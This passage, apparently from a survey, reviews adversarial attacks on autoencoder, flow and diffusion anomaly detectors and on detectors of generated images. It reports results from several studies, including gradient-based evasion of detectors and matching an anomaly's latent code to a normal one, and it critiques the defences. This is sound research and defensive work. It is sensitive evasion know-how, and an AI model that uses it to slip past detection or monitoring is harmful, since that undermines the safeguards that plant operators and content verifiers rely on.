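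| Images altered by PGD | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, adversarially trained | Fashion-MNIST, undefended | Fashion-MNIST, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.961 | 0.892 | 0.890 |
| Normal and anomalous | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.088 | 0.368 |
| Normal only | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.284 | 0.656 |
| Anomalous only | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.788 | 0.677 |

An attacker who could alter only the anomalies slightly reduced the undefended detector's AUROC on MNIST, from 0.964 to 0.939. The figure of 0.051 therefore mainly reflects how easily an attacker can cause false alarms. Evasion worked better on Fashion-MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.332.

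This imbalance does not appear in the linear example, where one step can raise or lower the distance between a point and its reconstruction by 0.14. A small change to a normal digit can make a deep network reconstruct it badly, and any bad reconstruction raises the error. Lowering an anomaly's error is probably harder because the output must match one particular image.

Adversarial training helped against altered normal images but made the detector more vulnerable to altered anomalies. On MNIST, it lowered the AUROC under the anomaly-only attack from 0.939 to 0.753. Lo and colleagues think the network overfits to the altered normal images.

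Adversarial training also gave limited protection overall. When the attack altered both normal and anomalous images, the adversarially trained MNIST detector had a false positive rate of 91.2% at a threshold giving a true positive rate of 95%, up from 22.9% without an attack. When 0s and 2s together formed the normal class, adversarial training barely changed the AUROC under PGD, which was 0.052 with it and 0.051 without it. Three variants of adversarial training borrowed from image classification scored between 0.295 and 0.366 on MNIST, similar to the ordinary version's 0.357.

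*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study on industrial data, examined only evasion. It used sensor readings from a testbed where the anomalies came from controlled physical attacks. A saboteur in a real plant might have reason to attempt evasion too, because slightly falsified readings could hide what is happening to the equipment.

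One way to lower an anomaly's reconstruction error is to add a random change to the readings and keep it if the error falls, which requires access only to the score. Another is to follow the gradient of the error. In tests, the autoencoder was vulnerable, especially to the gradient attack, as one would expect for inputs with hundreds of features. But the attacker could change every reading, so the results apply better to an intruder who controls the whole data stream than to one who has access to only a few sensors.

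Goodge and colleagues argued that many existing defences do not suit unsupervised detectors, and they proposed APAE, which adjusts the latent code at test time. Lo and colleagues replied that adversarial training does apply, since the engineer can alter normal data. Lo and colleagues' results partly support both positions. Training on altered normal data improves the AUROC when the attacker can change everything, but it leaves out the anomalies that concerned Goodge and colleagues.

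### Autoencoders with and without latent regularisation

The benchmark also allows a first comparison between a plain autoencoder and two that regularise their latent codes towards a prior: a VAE and an adversarial autoencoder. All three used the same encoder and decoder layers. Lo and colleagues altered both normal and anomalous images.

| Dataset and test | Plain autoencoder | VAE | Adversarial autoencoder |
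|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.051 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, PGD after adversarial training | 0.357 | 0.521 | 0.427 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.912 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.152 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD after adversarial training | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
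| CIFAR-10, PGD after adversarial training | 0.145 | 0.177 | 0.195 |

Without adversarial training, none of the three is usable under attack. The VAE's small advantage on MNIST comes mostly from the digit 1. With 1s as the normal class, its AUROC was 0.673 and the plain autoencoder's was 0.463, perhaps because a 1 has so few strokes that other digits start with far larger reconstruction errors. Over the other nine digits, the VAE averaged 0.022 and the autoencoder 0.005. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAE did better in all ten classes, but its average was only 0.223.

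Adversarial training widens the AUROC gap between the VAE and the plain autoencoder to 0.164 on MNIST and 0.170 on Fashion-MNIST, with the VAE ahead on both datasets and on every MNIST digit. This is evidence that something about the VAE helps, although an AUROC of 0.521 is still close to guessing.

It is less clear that the prior explains the VAE's advantage. A VAE's decoder is trained on random samples from around each code, and this noise could make it smoother whatever shape the prior has. The adversarial autoencoder also matches its codes to a prior, but without adversarial training it gained almost nothing on MNIST. If the VAE also sampled codes at test time, noisy gradients may have weakened the attack. The comparison also includes only one VAE, not a range of β values, so it cannot show whether stronger regularisation would help more or do harm.

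Some detectors that do not rely on a latent prior resisted the attack better than the VAE. Puzzle-AE, which learns to solve image puzzles and includes adversarially altered images in its training, had an AUROC of 0.295 on MNIST and 0.438 on Fashion-MNIST under PGD. ALOCC, a denoising autoencoder trained against a second network that judges its output, had 0.141 on MNIST, also above the VAE's 0.087. Training choices unrelated to the latent space can evidently matter at least as much as a prior.

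The CIFAR-10 results add little because the detectors barely worked even before the attack. Their scores averaged about 0.55, but the plain autoencoder's ranged from 0.311 for cars to 0.728 for deer, and the regularised versions have nearly the same pattern. A score of 0.311 means that cars usually had higher errors than the anomalies, so the error seems to measure mainly how hard a photograph is to reconstruct. When the errors of normal and anomalous images overlap this much, a small change to each image is enough to put most pairs in the wrong order. After adversarial training, the three detectors score between 0.145 and 0.195 under attack. These scores are all much worse than guessing, so the detectors' ranking is not a sound basis for choosing one.

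### Moving the code is a weaker attack

Another variant, directly relevant to latent regularisation, targets the distance between the codes of the altered and original images instead of the reconstruction error. Lo and colleagues found that this attack lowered the plain autoencoder's AUROC only to 0.773 on MNIST and 0.715 on Fashion-MNIST.

For anomalies, this loss rewards leaving the code unchanged, so in effect the attack works only on normal images. It is therefore better compared with the attack on the error of normal images alone, which reached 0.167 on MNIST and 0.284 on Fashion-MNIST, than with the 0.051 result. The difference is still large. The image changes that move a code furthest are apparently not the ones that raise the error most, so a defence designed to keep codes from moving may address the wrong changes.

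### Attacks without access to the model

For the black-box tests, Lo and colleagues generated the altered images using a substitute detector, GPND, which extends the adversarial autoencoder, and then tested them on the target detector. They used the momentum version of the gradient attack, which transfers better between models.

Knowledge of the model made a large difference on MNIST, where the transferred attack left an AUROC of 0.790, and on MVTec-AD, where it lowered the AUROC only from 0.667 to 0.595. On CIFAR-10 and ShanghaiTech, however, the transferred attack more than halved the AUROC, to 0.227 and 0.220. The substitute model used the same kind of encoder and decoder layers as the target, which probably helped the attack, so an outside attacker with a less similar model might lower the AUROC less.

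Adversarial training did not protect against the black-box attack. It lowered the AUROC under that attack from 0.790 to 0.691 on MNIST and changed it little on the other datasets. Lo and colleagues note that image classifiers show the same effect. Adversarial training can therefore make a detector more vulnerable to attackers who don't know its weights, even when it protects against those who do.

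Black-box tests are also a check on the white-box ones. An attacker with the full model should be able to do at least as much damage as one with a substitute. If the substitute attack does better, the model's gradients are misleading, and the model may be no more robust than before. The plain autoencoder passes this check because PGD lowered its AUROC much more than the black-box attack did on all five datasets.

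### When vanishing gradients look like robustness

Some researchers consider autoencoders naturally robust. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, placed an autoencoder in front of an image classifier and attacked the two together. On MNIST, with changes to each pixel limited to 20/255, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 30.6% without the autoencoder and 71.2% with it. At 80/255, the autoencoder gave almost no protection, and accuracy fell to 2.5%. On CIFAR-10, even at 5/255, the autoencoder only raised accuracy from 2.6% to 5.1%.

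Kim and colleagues used substitute models to test whether the autoencoder helped only by shrinking the gradients that the attack needs. The autoencoder also helped in this black-box test, so smaller gradients were not the whole explanation. But under a single-step attack, adding the autoencoder raised the classifier's accuracy from about 70% to about 89% in the white-box test and only to about 73% in the black-box test. Kim and colleagues accept that smaller gradients may have contributed to the MNIST result.

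An autoencoder that removes an attacker's changes from an image helps a classifier that receives the reconstruction, but it does not necessarily help an anomaly detector. The detector measures the difference between the altered input and its reconstruction, so it counts the removed changes as error. If the input is normal, this makes a false alarm more likely.

Gradients can vanish because each layer multiplies them on the way back from the output to the input. A weight matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, by factors called its singular values. If three layers in a row each shrink the gradient's component in one direction to a hundredth of its size, only a millionth of it reaches the input. The gradient then gives the attack almost no information about changes in that direction.

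PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so shrinking all the components equally would not weaken the attack until rounding errors became significant. If the shrinking is uneven, the few directions in which the gradient remains large determine every step, and the attack can miss a combination of changes that would do much more damage further from the starting point.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, propose a loss that still provides a direction when the gradient from the output has faded. Their method, GRILL, measures how far the attack has moved the final output, written δ*, and how far it has moved the representation after each intermediate layer k, written δ_k. It then maximises

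$$\delta^{*}\sum_k\delta_k$$

By the product rule, the gradient of this loss is

$$\left(\sum_k\delta_k\right)\nabla\delta^{*}+\delta^{*}\sum_k\nabla\delta_k$$

If the gradient of δ* is close to zero, the first term becomes small, but the second still contains gradients from earlier layers, where the signal has passed through fewer steps that shrink it. Multiplying by δ* keeps the size of the output change in the objective. Dropping that factor and only adding up the layer distances made the attack weaker.

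The GRILL experiments covered five autoencoders, searching each time for a single alteration that would distort the reconstructions of many images. NVAE, a VAE with many layers of latent codes, had near-zero singular values throughout, and GRILL increased the distortion by 38% to 57% over earlier attacks. DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, had near-zero singular values mainly in the last layer of its encoder, and GRILL increased the distortion by 14% to 16%. A β-VAE and a masked autoencoder had few very small singular values, and on these GRILL did about as well as the best existing attack. The results fit well with the explanation that GRILL helps most where singular values are near zero, except that it also gained up to 13% on a VAE with a total-correlation penalty, whose singular values did not shrink severely.

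Because decoding is slow in NVAE and DiffAE, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL on these two models only with attacks on the latent codes. GRILL's largest gain might have been smaller against an attack on the reconstruction.

The results for regularised autoencoders are more worrying when a defence is in place. The defence moves each latent code towards more probable values before decoding, and the attacks were designed to account for it. GRILL caused up to 78% more distortion than the strongest earlier attack on the defended β-VAE, and up to 35% more on the defended VAE with the total-correlation penalty. Testing the defended β-VAE with only the earlier attack would have considerably overestimated its robustness.

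These figures all measure how much the attacks distort reconstructions, not how many anomalies the detector misses. Distorting a reconstruction usually raises the error of a normal input, but it does not help an anomaly pass as normal.

Reconstruction-error attacks are also less exposed to vanishing gradients than the attacks that GRILL improves on. If the network blocks every signal, J is zero, but the gradient of the squared error still contains the term 2(x − f(x)). An attacker can raise the error by moving the input along this term, away from the reconstruction, or lower it by moving the input the opposite way. This may be part of why five steps of PGD were enough to ruin the plain autoencoder. A latent score has no such term, because its gradient reaches the input only through the encoder. If strong regularisation makes some latent dimensions nearly independent of the input, a gradient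 attack on a latent score may fail simply because the gradient is too small to follow.

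## Attacks on likelihood-based and diffusion-based detectors

An attacker must change the likelihood that a flow-based detector assigns to an input, because the detector's steps are invertible and leave no reconstruction error to attack. Diffusion detectors do reconstruct the input, but they first add random noise to it, which might mask an attacker's small changes.

### How a normalising flow computes a likelihood

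A flow turns an image x into a code g(x) that contains as many numbers as the image. Training pushes the codes of normal images towards a standard Gaussian. The likelihood is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(g(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the code, which is highest at the centre of the Gaussian, and the second accounts for how much g stretches distances. If g doubles distances along a line, an interval of inputs 0.1 wide has the same total probability as the matching interval of codes 0.2 wide, so the density of the inputs is twice that of the codes. Each image has exactly one code, so the formula gives the model's exact likelihood, whereas a VAE has to approximate it.

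Calculating the determinant directly would be slow for a matrix with thousands of rows. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe how two common flows, RealNVP and Glow, avoid this with coupling layers. Such a layer splits the pixels into two groups, leaves group a unchanged and turns group b into

$$b'=(b+t(a))\,e^{s(a)}$$

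A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from a alone. Because the layer leaves a unchanged, it can recompute both and undo the step. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the values of s.

Training therefore rewards stretching, but a large s also pushes the code away from the centre unless b + t(a) is close to zero, so −t(a) has to predict b well. If the prediction for one pixel is off by 0.01 and the layer stretches the difference by a factor of 100, the code is 1 and the pixel adds 4.6 − 0.5 − 0.9 = 3.2 to the log-likelihood, where 4.6 is ln 100 and the other two terms come from the Gaussian log-density. If the prediction is off by 0.1, the code is 10 and the pixel lowers the log-likelihood by 46.3.

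### Why a flow can prefer foreign images

The flow gives an image a high likelihood if it can predict the image's pixels from one another, whatever the image shows. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, and large plain areas are the easiest to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, and it gave higher likelihoods to celebrity portraits and house numbers than to ImageNet images. Another RealNVP, trained on pictures of clothing, gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

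The layers also learn to pass information to each other. In one experiment, each layer predicted one half of the image from the other half. A network trained only on clothing images has no basis for inferring the top half of a digit from the bottom half, yet the second layer predicted it almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded the top half in the bottom half and the second decoded it.

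Maximum likelihood training does not prevent a model from assigning high density to out-of-distribution images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that moving probability away from the space between training images can make the density at any chosen out-of-distribution images arbitrarily high, while leaving the density at every training image unchanged. The original and altered models have the same training objective value, so the architecture largely determines which images count as anomalous. Flows did separate two datasets when training explicitly lowered the likelihood of one, so the problem is not a lack of capacity.

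Narrowing the network that computes s and t made the clothing model assign higher likelihood to clothing than to digits, but a model trained on portraits still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers. Training the flow on features from an image classifier instead of pixels worked better. The AUROC was close to 1 when portraits or house numbers were the normal class, but only 0.73 with CIFAR-10 as the normal class and house numbers as the anomalies.

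### The best attack on a linear flow

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, began with a flow simple enough to analyse exactly. If g is linear, the model is a Gaussian with some mean μ and covariance K, and

$$\log p(x)=\text{const}-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\top}K^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The Gaussian log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. If the data vary equally in every direction, the attack that lowers the likelihood most moves the input straight away from the mean. If the input is at the mean, the strongest attack moves it along the direction in which normal data vary least. For example, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in two directions, a step of 0.3 from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by 0.045 along the first direction and by 4.5 along the second.

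They also worked out what adversarial training does when the data vary equally in every direction. Each round leaves the mean where it is and widens the Gaussian. If the rounds together multiply the variance by c, an attack lowers the log-likelihood by only 1/c as much as before, while the average log-likelihood of unaltered data in n dimensions falls by

$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\ln c+\frac{1}{c}-1\right)$$

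In ten dimensions, halving the effect of the attack costs about 1 nat, and reducing it to a quarter costs about 3.2.

Widening the Gaussian makes the likelihood more stable, which Pope and colleagues count as provable robustness, but it does not improve detection. Multiplying the variance by c divides every difference between two log-likelihoods by c, including the difference between a normal input and an anomaly. The ranking still depends only on distance from the mean, so widening leaves the AUROC unchanged, with or without an attack.

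Adversarial training does not stabilise the likelihood if the attacker adds the same perturbation to every input. The model then learns a shifted mean with the same covariance, and the same perturbation works again.

### Attacks on deep flows

Pope and colleagues attacked Glow and RealNVP by running PGD directly on the likelihood. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a higher figure means a less likely image. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would score 8.

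The table gives averages for normal test images that the attack made less likely. Hybrid training uses unaltered and attacked images in equal numbers.

| Largest change, in brightness levels | CIFAR-10, ordinary Glow | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, hybrid training | Bedrooms, ordinary Glow | Bedrooms, adversarial training | Bedrooms, hybrid training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
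| 1 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 27.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

A change of one brightness level nearly doubles the CIFAR-10 figure. The figure of two million at a limit of 8 probably comes from a minority of images with enormous values, since the example shown, a frog, rose only from 1.6 to 150. Either 150 or two million would set off a false alarm.

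Random noise is much less harmful than PGD. On RealNVP, with a limit of 8, noise raised the figure for portraits from 2.9 to 5.8, while PGD raised it to 14.3 in ten steps and 24.9 in fifty. For bedrooms, noise raised it from 2.7 to 4.8, and fifty steps of PGD raised it to 19.8.

The reward for stretching probably explains much of this sensitivity. In the earlier example, the layer multiplied a prediction error of 0.01 by 100. An attacker who shifts that pixel by 0.03, about 8 brightness levels, moves its code from 1 to 4 and its contribution to the log-likelihood from 3.2 to −4.3. Later layers can stretch the difference further. Using the same prior as a VAE does not make a flow's map from image to code smooth.

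The attack can also make an anomalous image look normal. Starting from an image of random static, PGD with a perturbation limit of 8 found a version that scored 4.2, close to the 3.4 of an average CIFAR-10 test photograph. This evidence is weaker because it comes from example images of static, which an attacker has no reason to get past a detector. A smooth image from outside the training distribution may get past without any attack.

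Adversarial training worsened the likelihood of unaltered images by 1.3 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on bedrooms. Hybrid training reduced these losses to 0.2 and 0.5 while giving nearly the same protection. Pope and colleagues tested both defences with the same kind of attack used in training, not one designed to defeat them. They trained against ten-step attacks, and the RealNVP results suggest that a longer attack could do considerably more damage. The figures also cover only normal images, so they do not show how well the defended flows detect anomalies.

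Training a flow on classifier features helps it detect ordinary foreign images but does not protect it from deliberate attacks. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked two such flows, CFlow and FastFlow, on the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD. They used PGD with a limit of 2/255 on both normal and defective items. CFlow's AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0, and FastFlow's fell from 0.985 to 0.023.

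*InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes a flow detector as robust to adversarial attacks. The detector first runs a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with normal ones, and bypasses the flow's learned steps if they differ. On attacked frames from the video game Breakout, its AUROC was between 0.973 and 0.998. But the attacks were designed to mislead a program playing the game, not the detector, so the evaluation was not adaptive and provides little evidence about evasion. The detector also judged 50 inputs at a time, so a single anomaly among 49 normal inputs might not change the result of the statistical test.

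### Adding noise and taking it away

Cao and colleagues wanted a detector that would survive attacks, and built one called AdvRAD around a diffusion model trained on normal images. It scores an image x in three steps:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise ε, giving x_k = √ᾱ x + √(1 − ᾱ) ε. The constant ᾱ sets the proportions, and AdvRAD uses the noise level of step 100 out of 1,000.
2. Let the network estimate the noise, subtract the estimate ε̂ and rescale the result to get a reconstruction x̃.
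3. Compare x̃ with x at four resolutions, average and smooth the maps of squared differences, subtract the typical map for normal images, and take the largest remaining deviation as the score.

Substituting the first step into the second gives

$$\tilde{x}-x=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}}{\bar{\alpha}}}\,(\epsilon-\hat{\epsilon})$$

so the reconstruction error is the network's error in estimating the noise, times a constant. If a piece of leather has a coloured stain, the network has only learned normal leather, treats part of the stain as noise and removes it. The repaired image differs from the input, and the score is high. An attacker's changes tend to disappear along with the stain, and this does not matter, because the detector compares the repaired image with the one it received.

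Denoising before a separate detector has the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues placed DiffPure, a diffusion model that cleans images before classification, in front of CFA, the most accurate of the other detectors they tested. These are the average AUROCs on MVTec-AD:

| Denoising steps (of 1,000) | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.932 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.896 | 0.424 |
| 50 | 0.853 | 0.503 |
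| 100 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| 200 | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| 300 | 0.630 | 0.496 |

With little denoising, the attack survives. With more, the purifier repairs the defects before the detector can see them.

AdvRAD's average AUROC fell only from 0.939 to 0.811 under the same attack. On two other industrial datasets, it fell from 0.963 to 0.813 and from 0.932 to 0.878. But some products did much worse. The AUROC dropped from 0.944 to 0.390 for pills and from 0.792 to 0.389 for cables. Using more noise improved robustness. On four products, raising the noise level from step 50 to step 200 increased the AUROC under attack from 0.917 to 0.973. But without an attack, the average AUROC over all 15 products was lower at step 200 (0.914) than at step 100 (0.939).

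The noise cannot fully explain this robustness. At step 100 of the usual schedule, the noise in each pixel is roughly twenty times as large as the biggest change the attacker may make. But the attacker coordinates the changes over almost 200,000 pixel values, so along the direction of the attack they add up to about twenty times the noise. The denoising network must also be fairly unresponsive to the pattern of these changes.

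To allow for AdvRAD's randomness, Cao and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that averages gradients over 20 draws of the noise. It lowered the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.739 on one of the other datasets, and from 0.724 to 0.512 on photographs of cashews. They also ran AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks, on four products. Its version for randomised defences reduced the average AUROC to 0.756, compared with 0.969 under ordinary PGD. These four were among the products on which AdvRAD had withstood PGD best, and they did not include pills or cables. AdvRAD kept much of its accuracy under adaptive attacks, but its headline figure of 0.811 is too optimistic.

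They also offer a certified version, which adds further noise to the input many times and uses the detector's scores on the noisy copies. For a metal grid, it certifies an AUROC of 0.982 against any change with an L2 norm of up to 0.2. Spread evenly over the image, that is about a ninth of one brightness level per pixel, and the PGD attack above is allowed a change about 17 times as large. For bottles, the noise needed to certify the same norm lowered the AUROC to 0.665 before any attack. The theorem is also flawed. According to it, the average score is above the threshold if most noisy copies score above it, but a few very low scores can pull the average below, so the guarantee holds for the median score and not the average.

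### Detectors of generated images

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, reached a much bleaker conclusion about detectors that use reconstruction errors to tell AI-generated images from real photographs. They attacked three:

- DIRE converts the image to noise and back without adding any randomness, and trains a classifier on the remaining differences.
- LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and uses the error in estimating that noise.
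- AEROBLADE only passes the image through the autoencoder of an image generator and measures the difference.

The tests used 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each of four generators. A 100-step white-box attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255, reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to nearly zero. The attack was well suited to these detectors because it followed gradients through the whole reconstruction. It recomputed intermediate states instead of storing them, since storing them for a long chain of denoising steps would need too much memory.

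Attacks built on a different detector and a different generator left the target detector with average accuracies between 49% and 52%. In these cases, the detector tended to put every image in the same class. This makes it useless, but does not always help the attacker, because a fake cannot pass if the detector labels every image as fake.

Purification did not restore the detectors' accuracy. For two of the generators, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues argue that the attack survives purification because it was optimised against a similar process of adding and removing noise. However, purifying unattacked images also lowered accuracy, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. This suggests a simpler explanation, that purification removes the evidence the detectors need.

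The attacks in this test were adapted to the detectors but not to the purification. An attack on both could only make the result worse, so the negative finding still holds.

After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%. LaRE² reached 90.3% on images from the generator FLUX, but only 23.1% to 38.5% on images from the other three generators. To save computation, the training for DIRE altered the reconstruction differences directly instead of the images, so the classifier may never have been trained on changes as large as those in the final test. DIRE's low accuracy therefore does not prove that full adversarial training would fail.

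### Does the size of the signal explain the conflict?

Both studies find that purification removes the evidence a detector needs, but they disagree about whether a diffusion-based reconstruction error can survive an attack. An obvious difference between the two tasks is that a stain on leather visibly changes pixels, whereas a generated image differs from a real one by a faint residue.

As with autoencoders, a faint difference is easier to hide. Suppose a defect differs from its repaired version by 0.30 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the repair stays the same, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 2/255 can reduce the squared error by about 5%. If the difference is only 0.01, the same attacker can either reduce the squared error by 95% or increase it more than threefold.

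Measurements by Jiang and colleagues fit this explanation. They divided the change an attack causes in the reconstruction differences by the size of the original differences. This ratio was about 0.9 for DIRE and lower for LaRE², the only one of the two trained detectors that gained much from adversarial training.

The 2026 study's larger perturbation limit (8/255 instead of 2/255) does not explain the conflict, because DIRE's accuracy still collapsed immediately at lower limits, and AEROBLADE's was only about 20% at 1/255.

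But detectors can fail under attack even when a defect is visible. Cao and colleagues also tested AnoDDPM, a diffusion detector that uses smooth, patterned noise instead of Gaussian noise. With one-step denoising and AdvRAD's scoring method, AnoDDPM fell from 0.840 to 0.231 on the same defects and under the same attack that left AdvRAD at 0.811. The kind of noise evidently matters a great deal. AdvRAD's own failures also extend beyond faint defects, since the cable defects in MVTec-AD include missing wires.

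A large signal therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. The clearest test would run AdvRAD on defects of gradually decreasing contrast, with the same adaptive attack each time. Neither study did this, and the two also differ in their use of random noise, their scoring and their measures of success. An engineer looking for faint discolouration should not rely on results for visible stains.

### What the flow-matching proof guarantees

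Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction in which each point should move to turn one distribution into another. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* simplifies this for tables of data. Its network f learns to point from each normal input x back to the origin, which means that f(x) should equal −x. The anomaly score is the length of what remains:

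$$S(x)=\lVert f(x)+x\rVert$$

If f has a Lipschitz constant L, altering the input by δ changes f(x) by at most L‖δ‖. The triangle inequality then limits the change in the score, just as it does for a stable reconstruction:

$$|S(x+\delta)-S(x)|\le(L+1)\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The proof is correct, but its guarantee weakens as L grows. Suppose an anomaly scores 3 and the threshold is 2. With L = 1, an attacker needs a change of length at least 0.5 to hide it. With L = 99, a change of length 0.01 could be enough. L can hardly be below 1, because the network has to reproduce the differences between normal inputs. Even with L = 1, an attacker who can alter 500 features needs to shift each by only about 0.022 to reach a length of 0.5.

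Every network of linear layers and ReLUs has a finite L, so the bound is not specific to this detector. It also holds for an autoencoder built from these layers, with output −f(x) and reconstruction error S(x). Such an autoencoder can satisfy the bound and still fall to an AUROC near zero under PGD. The guarantee is useful only when training keeps L small, for example by limiting how much each layer can stretch its input, and the scores of anomalies stay well above the threshold.

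A small L does not ensure this, because a network that outputs −x for every input x has L = 1 and gives every input a score of zero. A second proposition in the same work states that anomalies score higher on average if the network's output is wrong for them, but an autoencoder that reconstructs outliers violates that assumption.

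## Attacks that give an anomaly the latent code of a normal input

A latent score depends only on an input's code. If an attacker gives a forged signature exactly the same code as a genuine one, both get the same score, however different the two images look.

Researchers first developed this attack to make a VAE reconstruct the wrong image. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. An attacker gets the sender to pass on a picture of a kitten, but the receiver's decoder turns its code into a request for money. This scenario involves no anomaly score, so the early results bear on detection only indirectly.

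### Matching the code of a target

The attacker chooses an original input x, here an anomaly, and a target t, here a normal input. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, then search for the change δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;D_{KL}\left(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|t)\right)+C\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

while keeping every pixel within the valid range. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

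The first term measures how far the code distribution of the altered input is from the target's. If both have the same spread σ in some dimension and their means differ by m, that dimension contributes m²/2σ². Means 0.5 apart contribute 12.5 when σ is 0.1 but 0.125 when σ is 1, because wider distributions overlap more. A plain autoencoder outputs a single code rather than a distribution, so Tabacof and colleagues used the ordinary distance between codes.

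The second term penalises large changes, and C sets the size of the penalty. The attacker hardly alters the input when C is large, but when C is close to zero, the attacker matches the code even if this causes severe visible damage. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2021) drops this term and instead limits the length of δ to 1.

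Kos and colleagues also used the average code of all training images of a digit as the target, instead of the code of a single image. Against a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, the average of the normal codes is an obvious target because the distance there is zero. The attacker could also minimise the distance directly and stop once it falls below the threshold.

An output attack replaces the first term with the distance between the reconstruction and the target image. It is slower because it has to run the decoder at every step. Kos and colleagues needed 734 seconds to alter a thousand handwritten digits this way, compared with 236 seconds with the latent attack.

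An untargeted attack only pushes the code away from where it started. Kos and colleagues found that this normally fails to produce a reasonable image, since the distance between codes can grow without limit and the search keeps enlarging the change to the input. Limiting the size of that change makes the attack practical. Kuzina and colleagues approximate the encoder by a linear map, so the best change lies along the direction the encoder stretches most. The attack can cause false alarms in a detector that uses a latent score, by moving normal codes out of the normal region. It is poor at evading detection because an anomaly's code can move a long way without getting closer to normal codes.

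### The first demonstrations

Tabacof and colleagues attacked VAEs trained on black-and-white MNIST digits and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), with latent codes of 20 and 100 dimensions respectively. They chose 25 random pairs of original and target images and tried 100 values of C for each. Attacking the output directly only blurred the reconstruction. The latent attack could make the VAE reconstruct something close to the target, but usually required visible changes to the input. Changes as small as those that fool image classifiers left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

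The reconstruction approached the target gradually, roughly in proportion to the size of the change to the input, until the two latent codes matched. Further changes brought it no closer. VAEs were slightly more resistant than plain autoencoders, and the digits were much harder to attack than the house numbers.

Kos and colleagues had more success with the output attack. They mainly attacked a VAE-GAN, a VAE whose decoder also trains against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. On MNIST, the latent and output attacks worked about equally well. On house numbers, the model reconstructed about 85 of 100 images altered by the latent attack as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for the output attack. But the latent attack also made larger changes, with an average length of 2.80 against 2.36, which may explain some of the difference. On celebrity portraits, the output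 attack gave better results with smaller changes.

The attack's success also depended on the target code. When Kos and colleagues aimed for the code of one randomly chosen 8, their automatic check recognised none of the reconstructions as an 8. When they aimed for the average code of all the training 8s, it recognised between 12% and 100% of them, depending on the original digit.

They also trained a classifier on the codes and attacked it. The classifier almost always predicted the attacker's chosen digit, but when that digit was a 4, none of the reconstructions passed the check. Fooling a system that uses only the code was evidently easier than controlling the decoder's output. A latent score also depends only on the code, so an attacker may be able to lower it without matching a target closely enough to change the reconstruction convincingly.

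Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared latent and output attacks on 20 image pairs per dataset. For each pair, they plotted the remaining distance between reconstruction and target against the size of the change to the input, and measured the area under the curve. An area near 100 means the attack hardly worked. Some of the models were versions of DRAW, a VAE that builds its reconstruction over several steps and can use attention to focus on part of the image.

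| Model | MNIST, latent | MNIST, output | House numbers, latent | House numbers, output | Portraits, latent | Portraits, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, fully connected | 27 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 35 | 56 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
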